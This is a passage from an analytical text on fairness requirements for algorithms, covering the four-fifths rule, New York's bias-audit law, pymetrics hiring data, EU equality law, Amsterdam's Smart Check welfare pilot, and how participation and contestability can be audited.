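Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a sociologist and legal scholar, raised a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A test like this assumes that a person's sex is separate from their other features, so we can change it while holding everything else fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of those features are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society.

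Suppose a job applicant took two years off to look after a baby and captained a women's chess club. If we change only the entry for sex, we get a man who led a women's club and took a long paternity leave, and employers might regard him as very unusual. If we also change the club and the career break, we have to decide which features go with being a woman, and we can't settle that by testing. In another work, quoted by Selbst and colleagues, Kohler-Hausmann writes that understanding discrimination takes "situated cultural knowledge" about a society's categories.

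The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replies in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that many experiments on discrimination change a signal of race, such as the name on a CV, rather than anyone's race. Researchers then see whether employers respond differently. We can interpret such an experiment without first settling what race is.

This reply works well for software, which receives only signals. "The recommendation stays the same when only the recorded sex changes" is a clear requirement, and if a program fails it, somebody should explain why the recommendation depends on recorded sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is stronger against treating a pass as proof of fairness, because a program could ignore the entry for sex and still mark down every CV that mentions a women's chess club.

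### What engineers do in practice

There is less evidence about how teams write fairness requirements than about how researchers think they should. For *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) searched in July 2025 for blog posts, reports and other non-academic writing. They reduced 400 search results to 65 articles and extracted 686 relevant passages from them.

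The most common definitions of fairness requirements were broad. Eighteen passages defined them as non-discrimination or equal treatment, and another 18 defined them in terms of ethics and context. Only eight used statistical criteria such as equal true positive rates. Of the passages on managing fairness during development, 55 concerned training models and reducing bias, 31 monitoring, 14 requirements and policy, and nine testing.

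Nguyen and colleagues conclude that practice is mostly reactive. That may well be true, but counting passages shows what people write about, not what they do at work. The researchers also use "violation" of a fairness requirement very loosely. Their examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from social media users, and doctors losing their skills by relying on AI. Both are harmful, but neither shows that a team had written a fairness requirement and broken it.

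Academic research has a similar gap. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) classified 95 studies by the stage of development they addressed, counting some more than once.

| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Planning | 7 |
| Design | 24 |
| Implementation | 46 |
| Testing | 38 |
| Deployment | 7 |
| Maintenance | 9 |

Only six of the 95 studies addressed how to define the problem that a machine learning system should solve, although the health-care algorithm went wrong at that point by predicting costs instead of illness. In 82 of the studies, all the authors worked at universities or research centres. Nepomuceno and Petrillo rated 50 studies as early-stage work, validated at most in conditions resembling real use, and only 11 as close to finished products.

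The studies also relied heavily on the same data. Forty-eight used the census dataset on which Galhotra and colleagues tested Themis, and 37 used the German credit dataset. A method that works on both may still fail at a hospital, which is another example of the portability trap. But the search for studies used only one database, required the words "software" and "fairness", and excluded papers shorter than eight pages, so it probably missed relevant work on requirements.

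Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, tried to observe the early stage directly. They gave 27 pairs of software students 24 proposed features for a loan system, such as extra scrutiny for applicants from poor neighbourhoods. Three reviewers had already classified eight features as promoting fairness, eight as threatening it and eight as neutral. Each pair rated every feature from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). The researchers then compared the 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQ student with the other 14.

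| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-promoting features rated 4 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Fairness-threatening features rated 1 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Total "pro-fairness" ratings, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Ratings that went the wrong way | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The title overstates the results. The diverse pairs were better at rejecting harmful features but worse at prioritising helpful ones, and the overall difference was less than half a feature. The researchers didn't test whether chance could explain it, and they chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after seeing how the students' backgrounds were distributed. The other pairs' averages, including those for middling ratings, also add up to slightly more than the 16 features they cover, so the paper contains at least one counting error.

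Both groups did poorly, which may be the more useful finding. On average, neither rated even half of the 16 features as clearly fair, although all the students had studied requirements. Some of that may be reasonable caution. For example, one proposal was to consider alternative data about customers with little credit history, which might help people banks have excluded or might introduce new proxies for race.

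### Models without a fixed setting

All of these methods assume that the team knows what the software is for, but the developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't. The same model may summarise CVs and answer questions about chest pain, so there is no single group of applicants, no base rate, and often no agreed right answer.

Developers can still test whether a model responds differently to different people. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), researchers at OpenAI varied the names of ChatGPT's users and compared the answers to the same requests. They found no overall difference in quality, and judged that fewer than 1% of the name-related differences reflected a harmful stereotype. Themis works in much the same way, but varies a field for sex or race instead of a name.

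Requiring a chatbot to give everybody identical answers would be a mistake. Like a doctor, it should ask a woman with abdominal pain whether she might be pregnant, but it shouldn't take a candidate's sex into account when writing a reference letter. A developer can therefore set requirements for common tasks, such as equally accurate answers to people who write in different dialects, and can publish the uses it has tested. It can't choose in advance the fairness measure or threshold for a lender that uses its software.

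That leaves most of the work to whoever uses the model for a particular purpose. A bank that builds a loan assistant on a general model knows its applicants, decisions and records, so it can write the kind of requirement set out above. It may not know what the developer changed in the latest update, so it would need to repeat its tests after every update.

### Four-fifths as a warning sign

The best-known numerical threshold for fairness comes from American employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, officials divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule is for jobs rather than loans, but the same calculation works for the lender, which approves 30% of group B and 60% of group A, a ratio of 0.5.

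The lender could reach 0.8 by raising approvals in B from 30 to 48 or by cutting approvals in A from 60 to 37. Like demographic parity, the rule can be met either way.

A ratio can also exaggerate a disparity or hide one. If an employer hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but one different decision could have made the rates equal. If it accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of 0.92 looks fair, yet the second group is rejected five times as often. Auditors therefore often combine the ratio with a test of statistical significance. The lender fails that test too, since chance would very rarely produce a gap of 30 percentage points between two groups of 100.

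Failing the rule doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. As Selbst and colleagues explain, the employer may respond that its selection test is job-related and necessary for the business. The person complaining can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would discriminate less. Even perfect predictions would leave the lender's ratio at 0.5. The dispute would then be whether repayment is a legitimate basis for lending and whether, say, smaller loans would let more people in B qualify.

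Computer scientists often reduce this process to its first step. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises this as "epistemic trespassing", or making claims in a field where one lacks expertise. Bian and You, for example, list "disparate impact" as a formula that divides the marginalised group's selection rate by the privileged group's and requires a result of at least 0.8. They describe larger values as fairer, so a ratio of 2 would count as fairer than equality. The legal test divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so the ratio can't exceed 1 and the test can reveal adverse impact on any group.

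Disparate impact is the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directed US federal agencies to move away from enforcing disparate-impact liability. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general replied in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that state and federal protections remain enforceable.

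Employers therefore face less pressure from Washington but can still be sued by states and individuals. In the best-known case about hiring software, Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, is suing the software company Workday over rejections for more than 100 positions. According to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), the judge has ruled that federal anti-discrimination law allows Workday to be treated as an employer because it does screening its clients would otherwise do themselves.

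### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, goes further than the four-fifths rule by requiring employers to publish their ratios. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios each year by sex and by race or ethnicity. It must also publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

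For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or has decided that its tool doesn't count. An employer with poor ratios also has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

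Another weakness of published audits is that they may average results across very different jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for finance jobs through the same software, and another 100 of each apply for warehouse jobs.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
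| Both | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1 |

The combined ratio is perfect, but each job fails badly. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found a real but less extreme problem of this kind. They obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

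Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which easily passes. The researchers then examined each position that had enough applicants who had reported their race. Of 772 such positions, 136 showed a statistically significant adverse impact on Black applicants. Testing so many positions will produce some false alarms by chance, and after correcting for this the researchers were left with 10.6%, or about 82. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. (Dunham reports this as 26% of Black applicants, but the figure for people is nearly 31%.)

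Outside researchers had earlier examined seven pymetrics models and found that the company had trained them under a constraint to avoid adverse impact. A model can evidently meet a requirement on the developer's data but fail it with real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately, but New York's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers.

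Their results are also limited because about 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and the researchers didn't examine whether success in the games predicts success at work, a question that would matter to an employer's legal defence. But the case for testing each position separately, rather than averaging across positions, doesn't depend on either point, because people apply for particular jobs.

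Testing each position separately can also miss the harm to applicants who are rejected everywhere. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended 4% for none of them, more than would happen if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 under independent decisions. No single employer's audit could reveal this, so the software vendor would need its own requirement, such as a limit on how many applicants get no recommendation anywhere.

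### Europe's equality law and the AI Act

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that European equality law is even less suited to a fixed threshold. Under that law, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Judges decide case by case which people to compare, how large the disadvantage must be, and what evidence to accept, and the European Court of Justice has never set one number for all cases.

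Wachter and colleagues think this flexibility is mostly a strength, because it lets judges respond to new kinds of disadvantage. They still propose that developers routinely calculate a statistical measure called conditional demographic disparity and give the results to judges, regulators and the people affected.

In the lender's figures, group B makes up 64% of the people refused (70 of 110) but only 33% of those approved (30 of 90), which is a demographic disparity. The analyst then makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way. Suppose the approvals break down by income like this.

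| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Lower income | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Within each income band, B makes up the same share of the refusals as of the approvals, so the disparity disappears. This calculation helps a judge see what the dispute is about, but it doesn't settle whether the lender is excused. That depends on whether income is a proper basis for the lender's decisions, and on why so many people in B earn less. A judge might accept income as a basis for deciding on a large mortgage but not on a small emergency loan.

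This is a strong argument against turning equality law into a formula, but not against measurement, since it comes with a proposed measure. Flexibility has a drawback, though, because an engineer can't know before release what a court will decide years later. A company with good lawyers may benefit from that uncertainty more than a rejected applicant does. A warning threshold like four-fifths would give both sides a starting point, as long as nobody treated it as a verdict.

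The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers but sets no such threshold. It classifies systems for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk, and providers of these systems will have to check their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues expected these duties to apply from August 2, 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules. The new date for hiring and credit systems is December 2, 2027. Existing equality law still applies in the meantime, so a European employer can lose a discrimination case over software that the AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to check.

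## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare algorithm?

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam tried to build a fair program, called Smart Check, for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Officials tested it for bias, consulted the people it would affect, and gave journalists the code, so the public record is unusually full. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that comparatively few independent evaluations exist of the systems governments use in employment and welfare.

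Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Dutch state had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of defrauding the childcare benefits system. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

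### How the program worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall, or visit the applicant's home unannounced. A city official told reporters that investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations.

The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check. The program calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Nationality, sex and age were not among the features. The city's entry *Researchworthiness* in the national Algorithm Register describes three further steps for flagged applications: one employee checks whether the application is worth investigating, another investigates,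 and a third decides.

Officials hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in more of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. The city projected that the program would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

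Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the program, found that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people.

### The Participation Council's objection

In the autumn of 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other residents. Its members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They argued that putting everybody's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to Openresearch Amsterdam, a site that carries the city's account, they also complained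 that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The city dropped age and some other variables and carried on. This addressed the complaint about age, but the Council had asked the city to stop, and no change to the model could meet that request. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the Council's argument about proportion did not depend on emotion, since someone could believe that Smart Check treated every group alike and still think it wrong to score thousands of people to find a few.

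The city replied that the 3% figure covers only fraud, while Smart Check looked for any serious error, including honest mistakes that could leave an applicant in debt. A bias test can't determine whether preventing those debts justified the intrusion, because that depends on how much weight privacy deserves.

The complaint about democratic control seems well founded. Elected members of the city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, thought officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

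### Who gets the wrongful flags?

In May 2022 the city ran its first model on about a year of recent applications. Staff then re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse later wrote its own tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. The totals for the first model are below.

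| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged ÷ applicants not worth investigating) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Most of these figures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so judging the model by the share of flags that were wrong would have led the city to protect Dutch applicants instead.

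Amsterdam chose the false positive share as its measure of fairness. Officials had considered how an investigation harms a person who has done nothing wrong, and they wanted each group to bear the same amount of that harm. They decided against using the share of flags that were wrong because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions, not their effect on vulnerable groups.

Measuring fairness by the false positive share was a moral choice about who should bear wrongful investigations. The share divides the mistakes by everybody in the group, including people who deserved a flag. A reasonable alternative was to divide them only by the people who were not worth investigating. The figures imply that staff had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones as worth investigating. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, to match the Dutch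 one, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant with a correct application might well object that the burden was still unequal.

The city's measure did have a practical advantage, because staff can calculate it by re-examining only the applications that the model flags. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

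### Reweighting the training data

On the city's chosen measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team tried to correct this by reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give a widely used formula for each case's weight:

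(share of cases from its group × share of cases with its label) ÷ (share of cases with both)

Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff labelled 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants as worth investigating. Those 60 make up 30% of all cases. If nationality and label were unrelated, non-Western applicants with this label would make up 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so each gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 0.83. The 40 Western applicants with the same label get 1.25 each. Applicants labelled as not worth investigating get 1.25 if they are non-Western and 0.83 if they are Western. Each group now counts as if 50 of its 100 members had been labelled as worth investigating.

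Amsterdam moved its weights in the same directions. A model trained this way tends to flag the two groups equally often, which is demographic parity and not the measure the city had chosen. It worked anyway on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants ended up with almost the same false positive share. (The city's figures for the reweighted model don't exactly match its own bias report, but Lighthouse found the results substantively the same.)

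Reweighting can close a gap between groups by making results worse for one of them. In medical simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, it narrowed the difference in how often a model missed sick people. When the sicker group was a minority, about three quarters of that narrowing came from missing more of its members, roughly 82 extra per 10,000. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so nobody would have noticed the harm from that figure. In Amsterdam, the corresponding danger was wrongly flagging more Western applicants, because a missed case harms a patient but spares a welfare applicant an investigation.

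Reweighting could also harm other groups. Lighthouse found that the first model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other people, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city hadn't checked for this because its bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reducing bias against migrants as a whole might still leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off.

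The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Lighthouse concludes that reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". That overstates the impossibility result, since better predictions can narrow several gaps at once, as they did for the lender. If better data had let the first model halve its wrongful flags in both groups while still catching everyone it had caught before, the gap in how often the two groups were wrongly flagged would also have halved.

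| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | With half the wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Wrong among the flagged | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 |

Every gap shrinks when predictions improve. The trade-off Lighthouse observed was real, but it arose because the city reweighted the same data instead of improving its predictions.

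### The pilot

In a pilot, Smart Check then scored nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's records show it starting in April.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

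Openresearch Amsterdam gives a milder account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about performance is hard to reconcile with the totals the city gave Lighthouse. The claim that the bias analysis was inconclusive is easier to defend, but it depends on how often the model wrongly flagged men. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the rate of wrongful flags was 22% higher for women. If the rate for men was 15%, the rate for women would be 18.3%, and a 95% interval for the gap would run from slightly below zero to about seven percentage points, so chance could explain the gap. If the rate for men was 25%, the interval would run from about one point to ten, and chance would be a poor explanation.

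De Koning and others wanted about another year of testing, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The council endorsed his decision in April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* wrongly dates the shelving to the fall of 2024. Lighthouse's own methodology and the city's account both give November 2023.

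The city council had already abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), says an evaluation had found that the system wasn't working properly. The notice doesn't connect the decision to Smart Check.

### Several failures at once

Part of the trouble was that Smart Check was trained on data about people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, but was then used to score everyone who applied. The first model's figures for Dutch applicants imply that it flagged 44% of those worth investigating and 26% of the rest. If 70 of 1,000 applicants were worth investigating, in line with the 7% that staff flagged, a model with those error rates would correctly flag 31 of them and wrongly flag about 240 other applicants. Nearly nine in ten flags would be mistakes, compared with four in ten on the data in the table.

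The threshold made this worse. Lighthouse thinks it was too low for the pilot and that the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising it. But the threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody has given a firm explanation for that.

The label was also doubtful, because the city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. A false positive may therefore mean only that the model disagreed with a member of staff. Suppose prejudice had led staff to wrongly label 5 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants as investigation worthy, and the first model had flagged all of them. Its real false positive share for that group would have been 22.7% instead of the measured 17.7%, and no test that relied on the same labels could have revealed the error.

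The Participation Council's objection would have applied even with representative data, a suitable threshold and perfect labels. De Zwart came to a similar view, and in November 2023 he advised the city to end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. An engineer could calculate false positive shares for either program, but those shares wouldn't show which one to build. IJmker and some colleagues also questioned the cost, which the city estimated at €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. One of them suggested that the money could have paid for staff to contact residents personally.

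### The staff were biased too

Defenders of measurement can fairly point out that it exposed the failure in Amsterdam. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Without the figures from the pilot, Amsterdam might have kept a program that its officials believed was fair.

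The same history shows the risk of relying on a good score. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. That was a reasonable reading of the tests at the time. But the tests measured how the model performed on past applications, which was enough to justify a trial, as the city decided, but little more.

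Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a program. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Ending Smart Check therefore meant going back to a process with known biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls going back a decision in its own right. The consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human beings.

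Nobody can say whether staff would have treated the pilot's applicants more fairly than the model did. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it to. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. The Algorithm Register describes staff checking the model's results, which may explain the discrepancy, but such a check doesn't show whom the staff would have picked without the model.

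Groot Wassink applied different standards to the program and to the city's staff. Openresearch Amsterdam explains that he stopped the program because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No test could have provided that certainty. Yet in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council written in 2024, he accepts that the city can't prevent bias among its staff, because everybody has some.

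One argument for being stricter with software than with caseworkers is that a flawed model affects every applicant, while caseworkers differ from one another and a colleague may notice a mistake. Henk Kroon, who helps people on welfare, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that errors would become harder to correct. But the city had found a pattern across its caseworkers' decisions, so their individual differences had not cancelled out.

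The city had options beyond choosing between the program and the caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council told reporters that the existing process discriminated and that the Council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the constant demands for paperwork, and its distrust of applicants.

Groot Wassink's letter proposes a better way to test the staff for bias. Investigators would still check cases that looked suspicious, but would also check some at random. If the random checks found errors equally often among men and women while staff kept singling out women, the city would have good evidence of bias, because the random checks wouldn't depend on whom the staff already suspected. They would also provide the kind of training data that Smart Check lacked. The city had postponed its promised report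 on human bias in the welfare process several times, and still hadn't produced it when the journalists published their findings in June 2025.

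## Can participation and the right to contest a decision be written as requirements?

Amsterdam's Participation Council met city officials three times and could not stop the project. Those meetings would have satisfied a requirement to consult the people affected. Whether they should be enough depends on why those people's participation matters, and there are two quite different reasons.

One reason to involve the people a system affects is that they know things its designers don't. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes how planners in Denver assumed that the residents of a poor neighbourhood needed lessons in shopping, because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a wage or welfare cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to help create places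 to borrow money instead.

Software designers sometimes overlook the needs of the people their systems affect. The research institute Data & Society (2023) describes how privileged people designed online benefits systems for users like themselves, leaving poor, elderly and non-English-speaking applicants struggling to claim. Boston never adopted a program for setting school start times, although its makers had tried to reduce racial disparities. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program's makers had overlooked important values and constraints of the people it would affect.

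The other reason is that somebody has to settle disputed questions of value, and programmers have no special right to settle them. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where the shift to algorithms prioritized total benefit over other considerations, such as what patients deserve, without much public debate. He thinks the worst case is technologists choosing whichever goal is easiest to program.

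These reasons call for different kinds of participation. Denver's planners only had to ask and listen, but if people are entitled to settle a question, they also need some power over the answer.

### Eight rungs

Sherry Arnstein advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal scheme for renewing poor neighbourhoods. She sorted what officials called participation into eight rungs of a ladder, by how much power it gave people. The examples below apply her rungs to an agency that wants software to choose which welfare claims to investigate.

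| Rung | What it might mean for claimants |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Their own organisation runs the system |
| 7. Delegated power | They hold most seats on the board that approves it |
| 6. Partnership | They and the officials must agree on the rules |
| 5. Placation | Two of them sit on a board of twelve |
| 4. Consultation | They answer a survey |
| 3. Informing | They get a leaflet |
| 2. Therapy | They attend classes on filling in forms correctly |
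| 1. Manipulation | Their names appear on a committee that approves whatever officials propose |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation non-participation and the next three tokenism. She complained that officials measured participation by counting how many people came to meetings, took brochures home or answered questionnaires.

A meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, shows what measures of participation can miss. In a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white, officials wanted to build four play areas in the white part and two in the Black part. When Black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical explanation of land costs. Most of the residents plainly didn't understand it, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers thought the city could have afforded a more equal one. An auditor who checked only attendance and the final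 endorsement would have found nothing wrong, although counting the play areas would have revealed the inequality.

Power can also be measured by counting seats or money. In New Haven, a residents' corporation had 11 of the 21 seats on the planning board and controlled $110,000 of a $117,000 grant. Philadelphia's residents had only 5 of 11 seats, but no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and negotiated any disagreements. New Haven would rank higher under a requirement about seats, although Philadelphia's veto may have given residents more power. In both cities, the council could still reject the final plan. Auditors would learn more by checking what happens when residents reject a proposal.

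A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder of participation isn't always fairer. Few defendants would want their neighbours to run the program that decides who waits for trial in jail. Arnstein took seriously the objections that community control costs more and can benefit opportunists, and she stressed that people want different things within both the powerful and the powerless groups.

### Four conditions for saying no to a patient

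Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed the best-known conditions for a fair decision among people who disagree about values. They were writing about health plans, which cannot pay for every treatment. Patients, doctors and taxpayers reasonably disagree about priorities, and no principle they share is precise enough to settle the disagreement. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what procedure would give a patient who is refused treatment sufficient reason to accept the refusal as fair. They called their answer "accountability for reasonableness". *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* (2018) found that 12 of the 16 studies that evaluated such decisions used this framework.

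Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* proposes applying it to algorithms, because choosing between conflicting fairness measures also creates winners and losers who can't all get what they reasonably want. Here is one way to turn the four conditions into requirements for a benefits agency.

| Condition | What an auditor could check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are public | The agency has published its fairness measure, its reasons, and who gains and loses | Whether these are its real reasons |
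| Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people accept as relevant | A public record contains every objection from claimants and a reply to each | Whether the replies are any good |
| Revision and appeal: people can challenge decisions, and policies can change | An official with power to change the decision completes 95% of reviews within 14 days | Whether the reviews are careful, and what happens to people who never appeal |
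| Enforcement: somebody makes sure of the other three | An outside body inspects every year and can suspend the system | Whether it would ever dare to |

Wong adds to the first condition that an organisation must explain in plain language how its system will affect different groups, and that using the system without this explanation is illegitimate. An auditor could test this by asking a sample of claimants what the system does. Pamuk is less hopeful about explanations, arguing in *Beyond Transparency* that publishing how an algorithm works, or telling people what would have changed their result, still leaves them dependent on experts.

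The relevance condition is the hardest to check, because Daniels and Sabin don't say clearly who counts as fair-minded. Wong suggests replacing it with the philosopher Gabriele Badano's condition that decision-makers should look for the choice most acceptable to the people who like it least. Suppose one policy gives a single claimant a complaint of strength 9 and ten others a complaint of strength 1, while another gives all eleven a complaint of strength 3. Badano's condition favours the second policy, even though its complaints total 33 and the first policy's total 19.

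This is more definite, but it is very close to maximin. The framework was meant for people who can't agree on a principle of distribution, and anyone who rejects maximin for incomes may well reject it for complaints too.

Wong also insists that people exchange reasons. He thinks it isn't enough to let them vote on which features a model may use, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did, because voters never have to answer one another. A record of objections and replies is some evidence of an exchange, but it may miss people who tell a story instead of making an argument, a danger Wong recognises.

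### What an appeal rate can tell an auditor

Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to check that people can see the relevant information, dispute the data, reach a responsible human and get a timely remedy. These requirements are easy to write into a contract, but the obvious statistics for checking them are harder to interpret.

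Suppose two agencies each refuse 1,000 claims, and their reviewers always reach the right answer on appeal.

| | Agency 1 | Agency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 20 |
| Wrongful refusals that people appeal | 20 | 20 |
| Correct refusals that people appeal | 20 | 20 |
| Successful appeals | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Wrongful refusals that stand | 80 | 0 |

At both agencies, half of all appeals succeed, but 80 people at Agency 1 go without money they are owed. They may not have known that they could appeal, or may have been too ill or frightened to try. To find them, an auditor would have to re-examine some refusals that nobody appealed. In a random sample of 200 of these refusals from Agency 1, about 17 would be wrong.

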